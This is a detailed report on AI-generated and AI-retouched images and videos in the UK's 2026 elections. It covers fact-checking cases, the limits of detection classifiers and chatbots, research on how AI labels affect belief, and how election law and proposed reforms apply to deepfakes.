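Detection tools have particular trouble with genuine pictures that have been retouched. Two photographs from the campaign show why fact-checkers need to ask what AI changed, as well as whether it was used.

An edit changed the meaning of a photograph of Sarah Pochin. When Full Fact gave the altered version to Gemini, Gemini reported a SynthID watermark. The leaflets in the picture also had nonsensical text. From these clues alone, a fact-checker could have said only that AI had produced or changed something in the picture. Comparing it with Pochin's original showed which part was false. Ben Bradley, a Reform UK official, also confirmed that the altered version was fake.

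The SNP's picture of Swinney had similar defects, but they had a different cause. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes distorted writing on supporters' signs, blurred faces and bodies that seemed to run together. At least two dozen social media users questioned the picture. Their suspicion was reasonable by the usual visual tests, and the image had been edited.

But news agencies and an SNP press officer had also photographed the event, a press call in Edinburgh on 29 April. Their pictures showed almost the same scene, with readable signs and a darker billboard. The party said it had edited the picture quickly because bright sunlight had obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". It did not say whether it had used AI. A voter who wants to know whether Swinney's supporters were there can tell from the agency photographs, whether or not the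 party used AI.

Classifiers could easily have made the confusion worse. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a test of five classifiers by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The testers asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary background details in 15 genuine news photographs, much like the SNP's changes to its billboard. Individual classifiers labelled between 27% and 93% of the retouched pictures as AI-generated.

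The two classifiers that flagged the fewest retouched pictures, Hive and Sightengine, were also the worst at catching edits that changed a picture's meaning, with Sightengine recognising only five of 15. A classifier that flagged every edit would have caught the Pochin picture but might have discredited the Swinney one, while one that ignored small edits might have cleared both. The samples are small, but the problem would remain with larger ones, because the amount of editing in a picture is a poor guide to whether the edit misleads anyone.

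People who want to dismiss a real picture can use these mistakes. Before the Makerfield by-election in June, two versions of a campaign photograph circulated. In one, a man near Reform UK campaigners held an offensive banner about Labour, and in the other his banner showed the Reform candidate's face. The Reform MP Lee Anderson presented the second as the original. Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026) reported that Siwei Lyu, a forensics expert, concluded that the second was the AI-edited one, partly because a nearby logo and a sign in a window also had defects.

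Full Fact found it harder to confirm that the first picture was real. It found no watermark or obvious glitches, but a good fake could also lack both. The best evidence was that a councillor in the photograph apologised for posing beside the banner. In both the Makerfield and Swinney cases, evidence from people who had been there was more useful than anything in the file.

There was much less to compare the Glasgow videos with. A real school visit might have left photographs or witnesses, but the press could easily miss a visit by a minor candidate, so failing to find any would have proved little.

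### Asking a chatbot

Many people would ask a chatbot whether a video is real. In February 2026 Full Fact began testing chatbots by asking several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about false claims just before it published its own checks, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

In more than a dozen of the errors, a chatbot treated an AI-made or edited picture or video as genuine. Grok, for example, did this with an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer responding to criticism of the government. Chatbots also made the opposite mistake. One Gemini model labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article.

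Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI and Google also objected to the method. Full Fact used a connection intended for developers instead of the ordinary apps, and according to OpenAI the questions contained links to posts, not the pictures or videos themselves. If the models did not receive the pictures, that may explain some of the stranger answers. ChatGPT identified an AI-made picture of a rally in Wigan as a car boot sale, and a Gemini model identified it as the back of a bus.

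Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently rejected the same claims when the company retested them. The retest is less reassuring because Full Fact's articles were already online by then. Several chatbots had corrected themselves by citing those articles. A chatbot may give the right answer when it can find a fact check, but it is much less help in the first hours, before anyone has written one.

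In the United States, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, avoided the problem with links by uploading files directly to chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the researchers used AI tools to make false election material, such as a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, and then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with pictures they had generated themselves. They still failed to recognise AI-made images when tested again after California's new law took effect.

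A chatbot can fail to recognise a picture it made because it has no record of all the pictures it has produced for other users. Unless it runs a separate check for a watermark, it has to rely on the picture's appearance and whatever it can find online. Gemini can do both, and its answers are easy to misread because they may contain a result from the SynthID watermark decoder or only the chatbot's own assessment, such as a remark that the lighting looks natural.

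Gemini has also confused the watermark results for different files in the same chat, according to Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site. Google said in July that it had fixed the fault. Its help page still says that Gemini recognises only Google's own watermarked content, so a video from one of Google's partners could go undetected in Gemini but give a positive result on the SynthID Detector site.

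## Deciding whether a labelled video still misleads

The "illustrative AI scene" notice on Abdullah's original posts was easy to miss. It came at the end of each caption, and Facebook shortens long captions, so in many cases viewers had to click "see more" to see it. Full Fact concluded that some voters may have watched the videos without seeing any warning that they weren't real.

After Full Fact contacted him, Abdullah removed the posts and reposted the videos with the notice at the top of the captions. It thanked him for engaging, but thought he should have labelled them prominently from the start.

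After seeing the original posts, the Electoral Commission said campaigners should use AI-generated material "in a way that does not mislead voters" and "label it clearly so that voters know how it has been created". It did not say whether a notice at the end of a caption was clear enough. The Commission's detection pilot leaves out labelled videos, which makes sense because someone trying to fool voters would be unlikely to mention AI. But voters who don't open the caption won't see the notice, so a labelled video could still mislead them even if the candidate didn't intend it to.

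Abdullah has a fair defence. The label was there all along, and Facebook decided where to cut the caption. He also disclosed more than most people. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined 43 realistic fakes on sensitive subjects such as war and elections, and found that only one caption mentioned AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) likewise found that candidates generally do not disclose their use of AI. But people click "see more" when they want to know more, and realistic footage of a man shaking hands gives them little reason to wonder how it was made.

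### A test for labels

To judge a label, it helps to open the post on a phone and watch the video once at normal speed, without expanding the caption. Rijsbosch and colleagues assessed posts similarly, from the viewpoint of someone with limited digital skills. The table applies three questions to both versions of the Glasgow posts.

| Question | Original caption | Corrected caption |
|---|---|---|
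| Do viewers see the label before or during the video? | Often only if they click "see more" | Yes, if they look at the caption |
| Does the wording make clear that the events did not happen? | Only partly | Only partly |
| Does the label survive if someone reposts the video without its caption? | No | No |

Moving the notice to the top was an improvement, but it changed only one of the three answers. The wording was still ambiguous, because "illustrative AI scene" could also describe an AI recreation of a real visit. A better label would have been "not real events", the words Abdullah used to Full Fact.

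The correction also did not help anyone who saw a copy posted with a new caption. The AI-made street interviews fail the test at the first question because they had no label.

### Captions, on-screen text and platform labels

Text within the picture does best on this test. It is visible while the video plays, it can state plainly that the events did not happen, and it stays in the file when someone downloads it. People can still crop or cover it on purpose, but a caption can be lost without anyone meaning to remove it.

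A mark on the screen only helps viewers who understand it, though. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged 141 posts to be AI-generated or computer-rendered, and 31 of them carried a visible mark in the picture. On 14 of those 31, the only mark was a small Gemini sign in the bottom right-hand corner. People who know Google's AI tools may recognise the sign, but it doesn't help anyone else.

Platforms also add labels, either because the person posting ticks a box or because the platform's software recognises a signal in the file. With these, viewers don't have to rely on the candidate. But their wording usually covers only the use of AI, and they can be as hard to find as Abdullah's caption. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the audit appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. On YouTube the share was 18%.

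Many posts get no platform label. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, including all seven made with Google's Gemini. Outside this controlled test, the platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43 realistic fakes on sensitive subjects. The researchers call these "deepfakes" in a broad sense taken from EU law, which also covers realistic scenes of people who could plausibly exist and so would include the street interviews.

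The audit did not cover Facebook, where both election cases appeared, and it took place months after the vote. It gives only a rough idea of how Facebook would treat the same videos today.

Platform labels also tend to disappear when someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their uploads where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, but not the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. A copy posted elsewhere may therefore get a label only if the new platform checks for the watermark.

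### Whether the wording makes a difference

The American Association of Political Consultants represents people who make campaign adverts, so it has an interest in light regulation, but its advice on wording is still useful. Its *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* rejects "AI-generated content" as a label because it leaves voters to guess what is real. It prefers terms such as "Dramatization", with an explanation that the events "did not occur as shown". It also recommends putting the label in the same frame as the content, in a form that stays when the content is reshared.

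Two experiments give this advice some support. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed what the post implied. Every label reduced belief, but "AI-Generated" reduced it less than "Manipulated" did.

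Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, asked whether the event in a picture took place, a question closer to the Glasgow case. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six AI-made or AI-altered images and six real news photographs. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label.

| Experiment | Label | Fall in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
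| United States, October 2023 | "AI-Generated" | 0.14 |
| United States, October 2023 | "False" | 0.23 |
| United States, October 2023 | "Manipulated" | 0.27 |
| United States, December 2023 | AI-generated, with a warning that it could mislead | 0.34 |
| Germany, April 2025 | "AI-generated" | 0.27 |
| Germany, April 2025 | "Misleading" | 0.28 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th. These effects are useful, but many people who see a label still believe the picture.

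The German study found practically no difference between its two labels. The small print under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media, so both groups had the same information about how the picture was made, which makes the result less surprising. Participants may also have taken either label as a reason for caution.

None of these experiments tested the label "illustrative", which sounds much milder than "manipulated" or "false". It may well correct a viewer's impression less than "AI-generated" would.

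Vague labels can also make people doubt things that are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that readers distrusted accurate headlines with an AI label because they assumed a machine had produced the whole article. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people in a UK sample also rated a written article as less accurate when it had an AI label. People would have to guess less if a label stated which parts were real.

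In an experiment with 105 people, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels on AI images seemed more transparent and made no difference to how much people engaged with the posts. The sample is small, but the result gives candidates no reason to fear that a longer label will put viewers off.

### Whether people notice and remember the label

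Small or late labels are easy to miss. Marketing Dive reported a test of commercial video adverts in which only 49% of viewers realised that AI had made the advert, even when a text label stayed on screen throughout. The figure was 46% when the text appeared in the first three seconds and 40% when it appeared later. With an icon it was 38%, barely more than the 36% with no label.

Similarly, in 2024 New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed political adverts with AI disclaimers to about 1,000 people. Up to 37% of them did not recall seeing a label, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

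People may also forget where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling the picture's origin. A voter who read Abdullah's corrected caption in April could easily have forgotten it by polling day while still remembering the school visit.

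### Viewers who know a video is fake

Viewers who notice a warning and believe it may still be influenced by the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with videos they made themselves, so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, American participants watched a fictional local official appear to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, people in the UK watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

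Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing. Afterwards everyone rated whether the person was guilty and explained why. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

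The table shows how many participants judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (first experiment) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Official, deepfake (second experiment) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real footage (second experiment) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake (third experiment) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
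| Influencer, real footage (third experiment) | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The figure was 12.0% in the first experiment's control group and 10.4% in the second's. Relative to the control group, the specific warning in the second experiment removed about half of the deepfake's effect. This is a strong argument for warning people, but the remaining effect shows that a video can still mislead them after a warning.

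Clark and Lewandowsky also looked separately at participants who said they believed the video was a deepfake, because some of the others presumably ignored the warning or thought it was a trick. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 who believed it was a deepfake still relied on the confession to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 out of 30 did the same with the influencer.

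The groups were small, and the 47.1% figure comes from only 34 people. The set-up was also unusual, because everything about the official was fictional and participants had almost no other information. Some may have treated the video as part of the story and assumed he was meant to be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, so a video known to be fake could have a much smaller effect outside the laboratory.

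Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, described a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact checks did not undo all of the damage. Giving viewers more reasons to doubt a deepfake may not help much, since *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that warnings worked no better when combined with attacks on the credibility of the supposed witness in the video.

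Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a candidate's invented scenes of his own campaign. A school visit is less dramatic and specific than a confession, and leaves a vaguer impression that the candidate is active and well liked. Vague impressions may be harder to correct because viewers don't notice themselves forming them. Like the participants in the experiments, most voters in Glasgow Southside probably knew very little else about Abdullah.

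This gives some support to a stricter rule in the AAPC's framework, under which consultants should not distribute footage that is the only evidence for a factual claim, whether or not it is labelled. Illustrative material is exempt, but Abdullah's videos look like a record of visits that never happened, so a strict reading would rule them out. That seems about right for a video with a notice that many viewers never saw, but harsh for one with "these events did not happen" across the picture.

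An AI label gives viewers a much better reason to change their minds about footage of an event than about a written argument. Footage of a rally is worthless as evidence if there was no rally, but an argument for paying student athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it. A well-known finding about written messages is therefore less relevant here than it seems. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans and found that an AI label made no significant difference to how persuasive they were. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reported that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average and that most participants believed the labels.

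In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make participants more likely to think the video they saw was fake, but it did make them less willing to accept a real confession. The researchers advise against such warnings. In earlier work reported by CESS, a social science research centre at Nuffield College, Oxford, 78% of people told that one of five videos was altered still could not pick it out, which helps explain why general warnings are of so little use. Warnings need to identify the fake video correctly, because a mistaken specific warning cut reliance on the official's real confession from 89.7% to 65.8%.

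### What labels do to everything without one

Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI content may assume that anything without a label is real, which would make videos like the street interviews more convincing.

The German experiment found a small effect of this kind. Participants who had seen labels on some images believed the unlabelled ones more, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. But the increase was clear only for the genuine photographs, where more belief was the correct response. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to distinguish from no effect.

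On those figures, even patchy labelling does more good than harm. Suppose a platform labels one AI image in three, roughly the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found for realistic fakes on sensitive subjects. Belief in the labelled image would fall by about 0.09, while belief in the other two would rise by a combined total of about 0.02. This assumes that a ten-minute survey predicts the effects of years of scrolling, which it may not, because habits take time to form.

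Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a more worrying side effect: labels can make people misjudge whether a claim is true. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with real or AI-made images. An "AI-Generated" label in the corner of the picture helped a little with false claims, raising correct judgements from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.

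The participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. An AI label can't show whether a post is true, since old or miscaptioned photographs can mislead people without any use of AI. A label about whether the events happened would at least tell viewers what they want to know.

### What disclosure costs a candidate

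Candidates have a reason to keep their labels discreet. The New York University study found that viewers trusted candidates less when their adverts carried an AI disclaimer. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites a more recent experiment by a researcher named Dempsey in which disclosure made candidates seem less authentic and less trustworthy.

The AAPC's research foundation recorded viewers' moment-by-moment reactions to a mock advert for a mayoral candidate. Approval dropped sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared, even in a version made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Large type reduced trust, while many viewers did not notice small type. The result needs some caution because the article gives no sample size and the AAPC has been arguing against broad disclosure rules. It is at least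 consistent with Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), in which Scott Brennen, who led the New York University study, described the harm to candidates as small, partly because so many viewers missed the label.

So the better a label informs voters, the more it is likely to hurt the candidate. Some of that harm is unfair, for example when AI has only translated a candidate's own speech. In Abdullah's case it would have been fair, because voters would have been right to be less inclined to credit him with visiting a school if a clear label had led them to that view.

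Failing to disclose the use of AI can also damage trust. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing the use of AI at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of it, but their trust in the institution behind it held up. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. The comparison suggests that prominent labelling is the safer choice for anyone who expects to be found out, although candidates are not health agencies. Without monitoring like Full Fact's, a minor candidate would have had little reason to expect to be found out.

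## Checking a video against election law

Abdullah had no legal duty to label his videos. Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* for MPs noted that no statute required parties or candidates to label campaign material altered with AI. The Electoral Commission could therefore tell him what it expected, but it could not make him label the videos.

Several other rules did apply to campaign videos in May 2026. They cover who published the material, false claims about candidates, pressure on voters, harmful falsehoods and damage to reputations. No court or police force is known to have considered either case under these rules, so the table contains analysis that a court might disagree with.

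| Rule | Abdullah's videos | Street interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Digital imprint | Needed | Needed only if a campaigner published the clip or someone paid to promote it |
| False statement about a candidate | Probably no offence | No offence |
| Undue influence | No offence | No offence |
| False communications | Probably no offence, under a different Scottish law | Probably no offence |
| Defamation | No claim | No claim |

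### Imprints

An imprint identifies the people responsible for campaign material. Under the Elections Act 2022, digital material such as a social media post must give the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter is publishing it. Printed leaflets have long needed the same details. The digital rule applies to every election in the UK, according to *Senedd Election 2026* (2025), a guide from Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service.

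Paid adverts need an imprint whoever publishes them. For ordinary posts, the rule applies mainly to parties, candidates, elected politicians and registered campaign groups. Abdullah was a candidate, so his videos needed an imprint even if he paid nothing to promote them. Full Fact did not suggest that he had broken this rule. An imprint would have made little difference anyway, because voters could already tell that the videos came from him, and a name and address would not show whether a school visit took place.

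Viewers of the street interviews had more reason to want to know who was responsible. But the duty to add an imprint is weakest for unpaid posts from anonymous accounts, even though an imprint would tell voters the most there. A private supporter who posted the clip without paying to promote it would not have had to add one. Nobody has publicly identified the maker, so it is unclear whether the clip needed an imprint.

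### False statements about a candidate

Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result. It applies before and during the election, and people who reasonably believed the statement have a defence. The separate orders that govern Scottish Parliament and Senedd elections contain equivalent offences.

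In 2010 an election court removed Phil Woolas, a Labour MP, from his seat for this offence because his campaign had made false claims about his opponent's attitude to extremists. The courts distinguish personal character from political positions, so the offence does not cover false claims that are only about a candidate's politics.

Abdullah's videos are closer to this offence than they might seem, because they falsely show a candidate's conduct and he presumably hoped they would win him votes. The wording does not limit the offence to damaging statements or to statements about somebody else.

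A prosecution would still have been very unlikely to succeed. Campaign visits look more like political conduct than personal conduct, and a court would probably read the caption together with the video. A post whose caption describes the scene as "illustrative" may not count as a claim that the visit happened, so the label would have helped Abdullah in court even though many voters never saw it.

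Section 106 does not apply to the street interviews because they make no claim about any candidate. It might well have applied if the same invented passers-by had accused a named candidate of stealing from a charity.

It is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a "statement of fact". Parliament wrote the offence in an era of printed leaflets, and Full Fact worries that police, prosecutors and platforms could interpret it differently. In April 2025 the Electoral Commission asked for the law to expressly mention digitally manipulated statements. The law plainly covers a leaflet that falsely accuses a candidate of taking a bribe, so it would be odd if it didn't cover a forged video of the same thing. Still, campaigners and police would benefit from knowing in advance that such videos are covered.

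Section 106 also prohibits knowingly publishing a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, if the purpose is to get another candidate elected. A British version of the Connolly deepfake could therefore already be an offence.

### Undue influence

Undue influence means pressuring people to vote in a way they otherwise wouldn't, or not to vote. An updated version of the offence was introduced for Senedd elections in 2025. Senedd Research explains that threats to a person's reputation now count as much as threats of physical harm, and that intent is enough even if the pressure fails. The penalties include up to a year in prison and a five-year ban from standing for the Senedd. Scottish Parliament elections have their own version of the offence.

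Neither case involves a threat. The street interviews may encourage viewers to join what looks like a popular movement, but genuine campaign rallies do this too. The UK Parliament's version of the offence, updated in 2022, also covers acts designed to deceive people about the administration of an election. That rule could cover a video in which an invented passer-by gives the wrong polling date, but not one in which he just says he is voting for Reform UK.

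### False communications and the Freeman case

Section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm to people likely to see it. The offence covers England and Wales but not Scotland. Scotland still has an older offence under the Communications Act 2003, which covers people who try to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety by sending messages they know are false.

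Both offences depend on what the sender intended, so a false message is not enough on its own. Abdullah wanted to impress voters, and there is no sign he meant to harm or annoy them. The maker of the street interviews must have known the voters were invented, but persuading people to support a party is not psychological or physical harm.

Police had already faced this difficulty with a much more obvious deepfake. In October 2025 a video showed George Freeman, the Conservative MP for Mid Norfolk and a former science minister, announcing that he was joining Reform UK. Full Fact's *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake* traced his outfit and the background to a video he had posted in April 2020, before Reform UK adopted that name. Someone had apparently used AI to change his lip movements and imitate his voice.

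Freeman's office contacted Norfolk Police on 16 October, and the force began investigating a possible section 179 offence, according to the BBC's *Police investigate Tory MP deepfake defection video*. On 4 November, *Norfolk Tory MP told fake video is not a crime* (White, 2025) reported that the force had found that the circumstances did not meet the criteria for that offence.

The force gave no detailed reasons, but the most likely obstacle was proving intent. To convict the video's anonymous creator, a court would have needed proof that they meant to cause harm. The creator denied supporting Reform UK and said the video was meant to show that "people are incapable of distinguishing fact from fiction", though this may have been an excuse.

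In *I was the victim of an AI deepfake*, Freeman described confusion and online abuse, and said that when he denied the defection, some people asked whether his denial was fake too. Meta told him the video did not break its rules. The police told him that they and prosecutors would like to act against this kind of identity theft, but that there was a gap in the law.

Section 106 would have been a poor alternative because Freeman was a sitting MP with no general election under way, and changing party is a political act. A Scottish politician in his position might have had a slightly better chance under the 2003 Act, because intent to annoy is easier to prove than intent to harm.

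In May 2024 a minister assured the House of Lords that existing offences "already address the use of deepfakes to malignly influence elections" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The minister's examples included the false communications and foreign interference offences. After the Freeman case, that assurance looks too confident, at least for deepfakes made in Britain by people who can plausibly deny wanting to hurt anyone.

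The foreign interference offence could apply to the street interviews if their maker was working for another state, but nobody has produced evidence of this. Proving it would be difficult because a foreign power can conceal its involvement, as Full Fact told the Commons committee examining the Representation of the People Bill.

### Defamation

If a deepfake damages someone's reputation, they may be able to sue for defamation. Scotland has its own defamation statute, but claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, as they must in England and Wales. Defamation is a civil matter, so the police would not bring the case. In *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, Mortimer (2026) notes that victims would face costly proceedings, often against anonymous accounts.

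Abdullah's videos flatter him and don't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. His rivals may have looked slightly worse by comparison, but that gives them no legal claim. The people in the street interviews don't exist, so they have no reputations to damage.

### What platforms had to do

The Online Safety Act also places duties on platforms, which are heavier for offences it lists as "priority". Platforms must assess the risk of people using their services to commit these offences and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Foreign interference is on the list, but false statements about candidates and undue influence are not.

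This leaves out a lot of domestic material. In evidence cited by Full Fact, Meta told MPs in March 2026 that only half of the coordinated networks of fake accounts it removes are foreign influence operations. But a longer list would not have helped with the two election cases, because neither appears to involve an electoral offence.

### The Welsh law that came too late

Wales has gone further than the rest of the UK towards banning election falsehoods. The *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* requires Welsh ministers to prohibit false or misleading statements of fact that people make or publish to affect the election of any candidate. This duty came into force on 27 June 2026, seven weeks after polling day, and the prohibition itself needs a further order.

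Cwmbran Life reported that the Welsh Government had called a ban in time for May "not feasible". According to the Welsh Government's *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the Act imposes a duty on ministers because the Bill's passage came at the end of the Senedd's term. If the Act had only given them a power, the ministers who took office after the election could have chosen not to use it.

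The future ban could be much broader than section 106. It could cover misleading statements as well as false ones, and statements about more than a candidate's personal character. But the Act leaves ministers to decide what counts as a statement of fact, who the ban applies to, how long it lasts and what to exempt.

A broad version of the rule could cover videos like these two if someone used them in a Senedd election. The video of a candidate's invented school visit is at least misleading. The video with invented voters is harder to cover, because it promotes a party and the rule concerns attempts to affect a candidate's election. But Welsh voters now choose between party lists, so winning votes for a party also helps the candidates on its list. A narrow version that applied only to false written claims by candidates would cover neither video.

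### The Representation of the People Bill

The UK Government's main opportunity to change the law was the Representation of the People Bill, which also lowers the voting age to 16. MPs first debated it in detail on 2 March 2026, two months before the elections, and several complained that it did little about misinformation.

Freeman told the House about his own experience. The Liberal Democrat Zöe Franklin wanted section 106 to explicitly criminalise the use of deepfakes. James Cleverly said the Conservatives would support "sensible, proportionate measures" to label AI-generated political material. Samantha Dixon, the minister responding, accepted that the issue "needs to be addressed more forcefully". Labelling, at least, had some support across the parties.

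Three days later, the Government responded to a Commons inquiry into the security of MPs and candidates. It promised to clarify section 106 so that it covered "emerging technologies", and said it was considering whether other electoral offences needed to mention deepfakes.

Full Fact (2026) acknowledged that the Bill extended the imprint rules and went some way towards strengthening the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers. But the Government had left out two ideas from its July 2025 policy paper, including a code of conduct to reassure the public that campaigns were not trying to mislead them. Such a code might have been useful in Abdullah's case, because it could have dealt with misleading conduct that was not criminal.

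The Bill moved slowly, and none of it was in force for the May elections:

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Second reading in the Commons |
| 27 April | Publication of the Bill as amended in committee |
| 14 May | Reintroduction in a new session of Parliament |
| 2 September | Report stage in the Commons |
| 3 September | Publication of the Lords version |
| 14 September | Second reading in the Lords |
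| 30 November | Lords debate on political deepfakes, during committee stage |

UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) gives the dates of the published versions. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records that, at report stage, ministers proposed a ban on political donations in cryptoassets. In evidence to a separate inquiry in April, Full Fact said that key amendments on online safety and media literacy had failed because they were outside the Bill's scope.

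Lord Doyle proposed extending the ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services, in UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*. The amendment would apply to adverts whether or not they contain anything false. Full Fact described both election cases as posts, so the amendment would probably have affected them only if someone had paid to promote them.

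### What Full Fact proposed

Full Fact wanted the Government to publish guidance on whether section 106 and undue influence apply to AI-generated or manipulated content, and to amend the offences if they do not. It also wanted a compulsory "transparency marker" for campaigners whose material "manipulates" how a politician looks or sounds. The marker would name the promoter and the person or party behind the material, and state that it had been digitally altered. Campaigners who left it out would face civil penalties.

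The marker is essentially an imprint with an AI label added. To enforce it, the Electoral Commission or the police would only have to show that a campaigner published altered material without the marker. They would not have to prove an intention to cause harm, so the question would be much simpler than the one Norfolk Police faced.

Full Fact's other proposals go beyond deepfakes. It asked Parliament to add section 106 and undue influence to the Online Safety Act's priority list, and to make the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, as they must in the EU. In June, it also called for large platforms, search engines and AI systems to label AI-generated content consistently. A YouGov poll that Full Fact commissioned in March shows demand for action, though not for any particular law. In the poll, 66% of UK adults said the Government was doing too little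 about AI-generated misinformation, and 9% said it was doing the right amount.

### The Lords debate and the arguments about a ban

On 30 November several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video or audio of politicians and candidates. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the Connolly and Freeman deepfakes. The Government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online, Mortimer reported. The Bill was still in committee, so peers could propose changes again at later stages.

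The Government is right that nobody can reliably detect every deepfake. This is a strong argument against requiring platforms to automatically remove anything that software flags as a deepfake of a politician, because they would also remove genuine footage. Politicians could exploit such a system by claiming that an embarrassing recording is fake.

The difficulty of detecting fakes among millions of posts is a much weaker argument against a criminal offence, because a court needs only enough evidence about one video. The person shown in it can often help provide that evidence. Freeman could testify that he had not defected, and Full Fact found the original footage. Some cases will be harder, such as a supposed secret recording of a private conversation, but prosecutors can decline to bring a case when they cannot prove that a recording is fake.

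The detection problem also arises partly because the offence is defined by technology. Full Fact thought AI had probably produced Freeman's voice but could not rule out a human impersonator. Under a ban on AI deepfakes, the case could depend on which it was. A ban on passing off false footage of a politician as real would avoid that question, and a skilled impersonator deceives voters no less than AI does.

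Free expression is a better reason for caution. Putting words in politicians' mouths is an old form of satire, and a simple ban would cover clips like the one in which John Swinney appears to admit that the SNP plans to do whatever it wants. Full Fact wants any change to protect satire and parody, and Freeman also wrote that action should not curb them. But somebody would then have to decide what counts as satire, and a hoaxer could claim afterwards to have been joking.

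Parliament could protect satirists by requiring proof that the maker intended to deceive voters. But the Freeman investigation probably failed because intent was hard to prove, so this requirement would also let some deliberate fakes go unpunished. Removing it would make convictions easier but expose more satire to prosecution. Requiring only campaigners to mark altered material is a reasonable compromise, because they could still publish it. The marker could spoil a party's satirical video, but that is a much smaller restriction than a ban.

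It is also unclear who would enforce the rules. The Electoral Commission depends on the trust of all parties, which would be harder to keep if it had to rule on their claims during a campaign. No independent body judges the accuracy of political adverts outside broadcasting. The advertising industry excluded them from its regulator's remit after the 1997 general election, and the Commission later concluded that the regulator should not take them on, as Full Fact told MPs.

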